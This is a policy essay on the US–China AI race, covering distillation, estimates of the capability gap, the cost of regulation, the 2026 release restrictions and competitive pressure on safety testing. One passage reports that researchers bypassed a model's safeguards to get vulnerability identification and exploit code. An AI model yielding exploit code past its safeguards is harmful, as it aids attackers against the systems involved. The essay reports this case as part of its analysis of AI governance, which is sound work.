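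China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms. In private, Chinese officials were slightly more accommodating. AsiaOne reported that at a July meeting in Chengdu they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

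The Chinese reply mostly defends distillation, so the main disagreement is about how much it helps. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Counting the exchanges can't settle how much it helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a few billion copied tokens would be a tiny fraction of a total that size, but a few thousand well-chosen examples can change how a model reasons.

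*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said in July that the American lead over China was six to nine months, and that it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled American models. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated in October that they were three to six months behind, and that this could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. Distillation therefore narrows the gap by roughly six to nine months on Anthropic's figures and three to six on DeepSeek's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the higher estimate. DeepSeek's estimate became public second-hand, but its researchers had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on distillation to one another.

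The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which The Business Times linked partly to American safeguards against distillation, points the same way.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was never shorter than four.

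Later estimates vary more, partly because they measure different things. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tests models on many tasks and combines the results into one scale. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

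| Estimate by | What it compares | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 |
| Chhabra of Anthropic | Chinese and American frontier models | July 2026 | 6–9 |
| DeepSeek researchers | DeepSeek's models and the American frontier | October 2026 | 3–6 |

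Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 for front-end coding. In Arena's broader text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until June, and it cost 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called it a very good model but thought it was at least four months behind, and probably six.

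The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found a much larger gap in hacking ability. When models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the best American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, something American models had first done only a few months earlier.

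### Why the measurements disagree

Scores jump from one model release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag: counting from the American model just below the Chinese one, counting from the model just above it, or fitting smooth lines to both countries' results. The choice greatly affects the estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, a little above GPT-5 and a little below Gemini 3 Pro, which puts it eight months behind by the first method and five by the second. Kimi K3 looks only weeks behind if one counts from Fable 5, which came out in June, though K3 failed to match it overall.

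Public release dates also don't account for models that labs have built but not released. When only selected partners had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, the company's public models were less capable than the best model it had. If American labs hold models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the American lead is longer than release dates suggest.

Percentages can make a gap look trivial. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in the spring of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. None of these figures converts directly into time. On Epoch's index, the original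 GPT-4 of March 2023 scores only 20% lower than GPT-5.5, which came out three years later and is far more capable. Also, if two models both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can't show which would do better on harder ones.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests. thezvi suspected that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and noted that Moonshot had reported its results at maximum effort, which uses a lot of tokens. Private tests avoid some of this problem, but outsiders can't check them. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that two of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 lagged most belonged to CAISI. This could mean DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests, or CAISI's tests favoured American models.

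Tests can also exaggerate a gap, especially when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of ten-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 85% of the time finishes about 20%. Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 may partly reflect this. The testers also ran only a few tests on it, and they switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the difference in what a real attacker could get from the two countries' public models may have been smaller than the gap in test results.

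Together, these figures suggest that Chinese models were usually about four to eight months behind in 2026, with a smaller gap in some kinds of coding and probably a larger one in hacking.

### Original Chinese work

Chinese labs also make advances that they could not have copied. DeepSeek's V2, from May 2024, used a new way to compress the data a model keeps in memory while generating text, which made it much cheaper to run. The reinforcement learning method behind R1 was DeepSeek's own, and researchers around the world adopted it. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came first in a global ranking of models on agentic coding tasks.

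A lab that copies other models might still top an individual ranking, since it can learn coding from one American model and mathematics from another, and the American agencies accuse Chinese labs of doing that. But a lab can't distil a new model design or training method, because the answers of the models it copies don't reveal either. Chinese researchers can evidently do original work when they have a reason to.

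Much of the best-known work by Chinese labs has made existing abilities cheaper. Being first to reach a new level of ability may be harder, and every model that led Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 was American. Even Liang Wenfeng expects the United States to stay ahead for now, according to ChinaTalk's account of his leaked remarks, and sees China's role as driving down the price of AI. So if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would probably keep improving, but they would have to do more of the exploratory research themselves.

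### What a slowdown would do to the lead

Suppose that both sides normally advance at the same speed and that the leader is L months ahead. The leader then slows by a share f for T months, in which it makes (1 − f)T months' worth of normal progress. If pass-through is d, the follower slows by d·f and makes (1 − d·f)T months' worth. The lead becomes

L − f·T·(1 − d).

For example, if L is 8, f is 0.25 and T is 12, the leader gives up three months of progress over a year. The lead then falls to 5 months if d is 0, but only to 6.5 months if d is 0.5. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, and each slowdown lasts a year.

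| Slowdown | Lead if d = 0 | Lead if d = 0.5 | Lead if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 months | 6.5 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Complete pause | −4 months | 2 months | 8 months |

If the leader pauses completely and there is no pass-through, the follower overtakes it and ends the year four months ahead. With a pass-through of 0.5, the leader is still ahead at the end of the year. If the leader instead slows by 25%, the same difference in pass-through changes the gap by only a month and a half.

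Nobody has measured d. Researchers would need to see a leader slow down while nothing else changed, then compare the follower's progress with what it would otherwise have been. Chinese labs don't publish how much they copy, and their releases are too irregular to show a small change of pace. Zhipu lost access to distillation and faced new limits on rented chips at about the same time, so researchers can't separate the two effects by looking at its later releases. An American slowdown might also encourage Chinese investors to spend more. If they spent enough, the follower would speed up, and d would be negative.

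Pass-through also rises over time, because a follower can keep copying for a while after the leader slows. Suppose, in a model like the one in *Agreements Have a Clock*, that the follower is 8 months behind and makes half its progress by copying and half by its own work. If the leader slows by 25%, pass-through averages about 0.1 over the first three months, 0.3 over the first year and nearly 0.5 over two years, because the narrowing gap leaves less to copy. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in about 11 months and then continues at half its former speed. A short pause by the leader would therefore do little to slow the follower.

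Pass-through may fall as Chinese labs approach the frontier. A lab with little left to copy has to do more of its own research, and as it gets better at this, its progress depends less on the leader's pace. DeepSeek's work on labelling its own data, for example, should make it less dependent on American models' answers. An estimate of pass-through based on copying in 2024 could therefore be too high for 2027.

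Blocking distillation similarly lengthens the lead but lowers pass-through, because the follower makes its remaining progress on its own. Suppose blocking all copying lengthened the lead from 8 months to 11 and reduced d from 0.5 to 0. The 25% slowdown would then leave a lead of 8 months, compared with 6.5 if copying continued. On these numbers, an American government that wanted its labs to slow down would do better to stop the copying first, even though it would lose the benefit of pass-through.

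The formula also assumes that a month of progress is always worth the same, which was already doubtful in 2026. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason, and thezvi remarked that "the months are denser now" when discussing Kimi K3's smaller lag.

With recursive self-improvement, the error could become very large. Suppose that a lab's research runs four times as fast once its AI passes a certain level. The leader is just below that level and pauses for a year, and the follower is 8 months behind with a pass-through of 0. The follower reaches the critical level after 8 months and makes 16 months' worth of progress, at the old speed, in the remaining 4. It therefore ends the year 16 months ahead, whereas the formula gives 4. If the leader had crossed first, it would have pulled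 away in the same way. While its rival was far below that level, a leader could predict fairly well how much of its lead it would lose by slowing down, but it would need a much more accurate estimate of the gap as the rival came close.

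## How much speed a domestic rule costs

A government that wants to regulate AI companies without losing its lead needs to know how much a rule would slow them down. Most existing and proposed rules require developers to publish documents, test their models or wait before releasing them, rather than slow down development. How much these rules delay developers depends mainly on whether they can keep working on the next model while they comply.

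### What different rules do to speed

| Restriction | Law, bill or proposal | Main effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Takes some staff time |
| Testing and audits | Illinois's SB 315, the EU AI Act | Takes staff time and compute, and may delay releases |
| Approval before release | The MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Senate | Delays products, and perhaps development |
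| Limits on data centres | Local ballot measures in November 2026 | Slows the growth of compute |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House | Slows development deliberately |
| Full pause | The open letter of 2023 | Stops development of stronger models |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A small team can do this work while the researchers continue theirs. Anthropic supported both laws. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure seemed the right requirement when nobody was sure how to test for the dangers.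 He now also wants compulsory testing by outsiders.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. GGI Global Alliance's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) gave August 2026 as the start of full enforcement. Technical standards for the Act were late, and in July 2025 more than 45 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, according to SoftwareSeni. The EU has since extended some deadlines, but mainly for sensitive uses of AI such as hiring, so the extensions did little to help developers of frontier models.

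Three bills in the US Congress go further than these laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have advanced models evaluated and could block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model was released, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, as Amodei has proposed. None had become law by early December 2026.

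How much an approval rule slows companies down depends on how quickly officials decide. Amodei wants a regulator like the one for aircraft, but he points out that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation. A two-week review would delay an AI company's products only slightly, while a one-year review would delay them by more than the entire American lead in 2026.

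Limits on data centres could slow AI development more than most safety laws would. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states and sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Supporters of these limits mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution, and few are thinking about the AI race. A company can build somewhere else, but if enough places refuse, American compute will grow more slowly. China also has abundant electricity that costs less than power in many parts of the United States, as Fortune (2026) reported.

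### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has estimated what the usual demands of AI safety campaigners would cost the United States. He began with bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In his view, their main expense is testing whether a model could attack infrastructure or help someone make biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests, and Alexander guessed they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a company would spend $25 million to do the same work.

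Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added perhaps another 1% for independent audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be demanded next. If American labs could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, under these rules they could train one about 9.8 times as large.

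Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a one-to-two-year lead. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, adding 2% to costs shortens the lead by three to six days.

The tenfold advantage is plausible, since Rhodium Group expects a gap of 7 to 12 times in 2027, but its exact size makes little difference to the answer. By the same reasoning, a 2% cost shortens the lead by the same few days whether the advantage is sixfold or twelvefold, though a country with a smaller advantage has a shorter lead to begin with.

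The budget for testing looks reasonable too. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips searching automatically for ways round the model's safeguards. At $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $0.7–1.4 million. Skilled people are scarcer than chips, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before a release to double the number working on safeguards against hacking. If some of them would otherwise have been improving the next model, Anthropic lost that work as well as paying their salaries. But no law required either company to do this, so a law would take extra money or staff time only where it demanded more than they already do.

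Alexander's figure for the cost of training GPT-6 is much shakier. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the total investment for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations at about €2 billion, including buying the chips. If a training run cost $2.5 billion, Alexander's $25 million would be 1% of it, before any allowance for delay.

The Future Society also estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the EU's rules then under discussion. It assumed a company would need outside evaluators, documentation, a quality management system and five extra employees on San Francisco salaries. For the model trained with 10²⁶ operations, this came to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment. For a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, the cost was 1.34% of the investment. The organisation was campaigning for strict rules and made its estimate before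 any company had to comply, but its result for the largest models is close to Alexander's initial figure of one in a thousand.

These estimates cover only financial costs, and delay may matter more. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation of the largest model would take 5.3 months. A company would lose little time if it could evaluate the model during training. But if it had to finish the model first, a rule that added 0.07% to its costs would delay the release by more than five months.

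Alexander's figures of 1% for each set of demands are also little more than informed guesses. He admits that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. If both were true, training would cost twice as much, and the same budget would buy half the compute. The United States' advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold. By his own conversion, it would lose about four to seven months, which is most or all of the lead that tests suggested in 2026. So his conclusion is sound for the rules he describes, but it doesn't apply to every future rule.

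### How the costs could grow

Rules could add up as Alexander's critics fear if companies had to satisfy them separately for every new model version. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the burden to be small, partly because only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Releases have since become more frequent. Zhipu, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash in August and GLM-5.4 in November. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that human experts will be unable to check such large and changeable systems fast enough, whatever the budget, and that software will have to do much of the checking. Annual audits like those in Illinois limit the problem because more releases do not mean more audits.

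The main state laws so far resemble one another, though companies also fear that fifty states will pass fifty different laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and foreign governments are converging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A company can write one framework for several states and report every incident by the earliest deadline any of them sets. State laws would slow companies much more if they required different tests or if each state had to approve a model separately.

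Congress could prevent this by overriding state laws, but it would then have to decide what replaced them. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a similar exchange of state laws for federal rules in September. The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place.

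Strict rules might also drive researchers abroad. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he said within days that it had no plans to go. A researcher is unlikely to emigrate because an employer has to publish a safety plan. A long pause would give researchers more reason to leave, since anyone who wanted to build stronger models would have to do it elsewhere, and some who left might not come back.

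Some rules could help the United States keep its lead. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect their models from theft, and Alexander points out that the same precautions make Chinese espionage harder. Requiring chips to report their location would help officials find smuggled ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) goes further and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this argument is about environmental regulation, and one review that Abiri cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is a reason to doubt that regulation must be ruinous, but it is weak evidence that audits would speed up AI research.

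Alexander is more worried about rules for organisations that use AI. As he describes it, the Colorado AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for decisions to assess each year whether it discriminated, tell people when AI was involved, and let them appeal. A frontier lab can easily afford to comply, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI at all. Such a law would matter most if the two countries are mainly competing to put AI to use.

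### A delay or a slower pace

A rule can delay progress once or keep slowing it for as long as the rule is in force. In the formula for the lead, a leader that slows by a share f for T months loses f·T·(1 − d) months of its lead, where d is the pass-through to the follower. A two-week halt makes f equal to 1 for half a month, so the leader loses at most half a month, however much time passes afterward. Under a permanent rule, the loss keeps growing because T does.

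The table starts with an 8-month lead and assumes that none of the slowdown passes through. The first row uses Alexander's estimate, and the others are illustrative.

| Effect of the rule on the leader | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rise by 2% | 7.8–7.9 months | 7.8–7.9 months |
| Development stops once for two weeks | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Each release comes a month late, but development continues | 8 months | 8 months |
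| Development stops for a month after every six months of work | 6.3 months | 2.9 months |
| Compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling | 6.1 months | 2.2 months |
| Development stops once for six months | 2 months | 2 months |

The row on compute assumes that the leader's effective compute would normally grow sixfold a year, as in the comparison of export-control policies, but grows only 4.5-fold under the rule. The leader therefore progresses about 16% more slowly. After three years, this has delayed it almost as much as a six-month pause would, and the delay is still growing.

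A month's review before release leaves the lead unchanged in this table, because the company already has the model and can keep working on the next one. Its customers have to wait a month, but so do any rivals who hope to distil the model. If the company had to stop work during each month-long review, it would lose most of its lead within three years. A licensing law therefore needs to state whether a company can use an unapproved model for its own research. If the law allows this, it slows the company only a little, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that causes harm inside the company or escapes from it.

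### The restrictions of mid-2026

The US government delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let officials vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), participation was voluntary and the government was still working out the details.

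Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected users who defend computer systems. Three days later the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

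Officials acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

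OpenAI had planned a wider release of its GPT-5.6 models but at first limited them to about 20 partners at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that the request went beyond the voluntary review in the executive order. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

| Model | Start of restriction | End of restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
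| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June, for some American organisations only | 14 days for them, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

The restrictions covered only the use of finished models, so both companies could still train new ones. The restrictions could still have slowed development by reducing the revenue that pays for the next model. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that in July, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 Sol for 23% of business spending on OpenAI's. At those shares, losing Fable 5 for 19 days would cost Anthropic about 0.6% of a year's revenue from businesses, and losing Sol for 13 days would cost OpenAI about 0.8%. These figures assume that no customer switched to another of the company's models, so the true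 losses were probably smaller. On the same assumption, a six-month delay would cost Anthropic about 6% and OpenAI about 12%, which could noticeably reduce their research spending.

Investors expected Chinese companies to benefit. By 19 June, Zhipu's shares had risen 91% since Anthropic's shutdown, and those of its competitor MiniMax had risen 25% (Huxiu, 2026, *Anthropic被禁，智谱却涨疯了*). Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, and its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" while pointing out that his own model was fully open (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). But Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the restrictions began, so they brought the model publicity without improving it.

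There is little sign that American business customers left Anthropic or OpenAI. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7%. The share paying for platforms that offer open-weight models, many of them Chinese, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Fortune reported that Chinese models made up 57% of the tokens that American firms used in one week of July on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Price was also another reason for customers to switch, since a million output tokens cost $50 on Fable 5 and $15 on Kimi K3.

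Kimi K3 came out about two weeks after Fable 5 returned from a nineteen-day shutdown. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported that analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027, and that its arrival might lead Washington to loosen its controls. But K3 took months to build, so the shutdown can't explain it. The shutdown also briefly deprived Chinese labs of a model to distil.

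The reaction of allied governments may matter for longer. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the restrictions as evidence that relying too heavily on American models was risky. France announced another €655 million for AI that month, and its prime minister said the country could not accept a new strategic dependence in digital technology. Xinhua has reason to emphasise such remarks, and France had wanted more independence for years. But allies had good reason to worry about an order that singled out foreigners. A safety rule that delayed a model for Americans too would give them less reason to look for another supplier.

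Two restrictions, each lasting two or three weeks, show that the government could delay the release of the best American models for that long without an obvious change in the technical lead, but they were too short to show what a year-long restriction would do.

### China's rules for its own labs

An American rule reduces the US lead over China only if it slows American labs more than China's rules slow Chinese ones. If both sides lost 2% of their compute, a tenfold compute advantage would still be tenfold.

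Chinese developers have needed official clearance for public chatbots since 15 August 2023, when the Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. If a service could influence public opinion, the company has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The service's answers must uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for testing models with at least 2,000 questions and keeping a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering content.

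These rules can delay a product by months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the government cleared the first group of services. Regulators were still writing the rules for much of that time, so later companies may have waited less. In 2024, however, an employee of a Hangzhou company told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first review for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months. By comparison, the US government held up Fable 5 for 19 days.

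But the Chinese rules affect release much more than research. They exempt models that aren't offered to the public in China, so a lab can train its next model while it waits. Regulators also dropped some of the strictest demands in their first draft, such as requiring companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the system doesn't keep most products off the market. Much of the testing is about political content. The testing takes Chinese labs time and money but does little to stop a capable model from escaping human control.

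The campaign against technology companies in 2020 and 2021 was much harsher. Regulators stopped Ant's share offering, punished Didi and, in April 2021, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. The fine was less than 5% of what Alibaba later planned to spend on AI infrastructure over three years. Fear among investors and founders may have harmed Chinese AI more than the fines did, but nobody has measured that effect. The campaign may also have helped in one respect. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argued that Beijing used it to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI.

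Beijing's limits on buying American chips have probably slowed its labs far more than its chatbot rules have. IAPS estimates that the H200s Washington allowed would have given China over 3.5 times the processing power it would otherwise have in 2026. By Alexander's conversion, going without that extra power means a delay of about 7 to 13 months, compared with less than a week for the American safety rules he considered. The comparison is rough, since China might not have obtained every chip and new chips take time to install. Still, a government that accepted such a long delay for independence could in principle accept one for safety.

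On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The State Council had already put a draft AI law on its plans for 2023 and 2024. One draft would give extra scrutiny to models trained with a lot of compute, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. If the final law applies to training, Chinese labs could face some of the same delays as American labs under the SAFE AI Act. If it applies only to public services, it will mostly extend the rules they already follow.

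## How companies in one country push each other

Chinese models were usually four to eight months behind the best American models in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were much closer to one another, so if one of them stopped work for six weeks, another American lab would probably overtake it long before a Chinese lab caught up. Much of the pressure to move fast therefore comes from inside the United States and would remain even if China had no AI industry.

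Companies have also changed their plans suddenly in response to rivals' products. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years later Sam Altman declared one at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini 3, and according to *The Wall Street Journal* he postponed work on advertising so that the company could improve ChatGPT. Chinese companies can have this effect too. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases".

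Nobody has measured how much of the speed comes from competition between domestic labs and how much from competition with China. The labs would still have reasons to hurry without China. In Gan's model, three labs race against one another with no foreign rival. China may have more effect on how the government responds to the race, because fear of China gives politicians such as Mike Johnson a reason not to impose a common limit on the labs.

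### Where the pressure comes from

Customers can leave quickly, because a business usually reaches a model over the internet and its programmers can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code. A lab therefore earns most from a model before a competitor offers something better. GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year after its release in March 2023, so an extra month of testing would have taken about a twelfth of that time from OpenAI, compared with half if the lead had lasted only two months.

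Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but found that it did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at half the cost per task. A customer who mainly wanted code had a good reason to switch. Still, companies may overestimate how many customers they would lose by delaying a release briefly. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose in July 2026, just after Fable 5 had been unavailable for nineteen days.

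Investors also expect AI companies to move fast. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations of more than $1 trillion each. Such valuations make sense only if investors expect enormous growth. AI shares fell in September after the heads of the leading labs called for a slowdown, and Martin thought this gave companies a strong incentive not to slow down.

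Investors have not always punished companies for restraint. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record when it listed on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later it announced it would delay its next model, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or that a safety disaster would cost them more. OpenAI took a larger step when Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

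The companies compete for researchers as well as customers. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that rivals offer top engineers pay in the eight or nine figures. Many of these people want to work on the most capable models with as many chips as possible, so a lab that slows down may lose some of them to one that doesn't. But some researchers oppose the race. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In July, more than 1,100 AI workers had signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to help pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief.

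The newest pressure comes from using today's model to build the next one. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, and Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to a summary by Fudan University. More code is not the same as more progress, but if each new model made research 20% faster, a lab that was always one model behind would work about 17% more slowly than its competitors. A lab therefore loses much less by keeping a new model from its customers than by keeping it from its own researchers.

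### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Google's response to ChatGPT is a clear case of a competitor's move changing how much risk a company would take. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely, partly because it feared for its reputation. In January 2023 *The New York Times* described an internal plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested in ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, though it called Bard an experiment and limited access at first. The newspaper later reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the release because they thought Bard made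 false and dangerous statements.

OpenAI came under similar pressure. In May 2024 it presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* reported that the safety team had about a week to test the model, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time. One person who had tested GPT-4 said it took two months to find some of its dangerous abilities.

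OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. That may be true, since a few days with good software can cover more than a month of manual work. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of. Competition may not fully explain the shorter testing, because frequent releases make long tests harder to fit in, whatever the reason for the releases.

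The companies have also changed their written policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

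Six months earlier, in October 2024, Anthropic had adopted a similar clause, under which it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the existing risk. This is the argument that rivals will build it anyway, applied to safeguards. The argument is sometimes correct, but each company can use the others as an excuse. If two companies each relax their safeguards because the other might, the public ends up with two poorly protected models.

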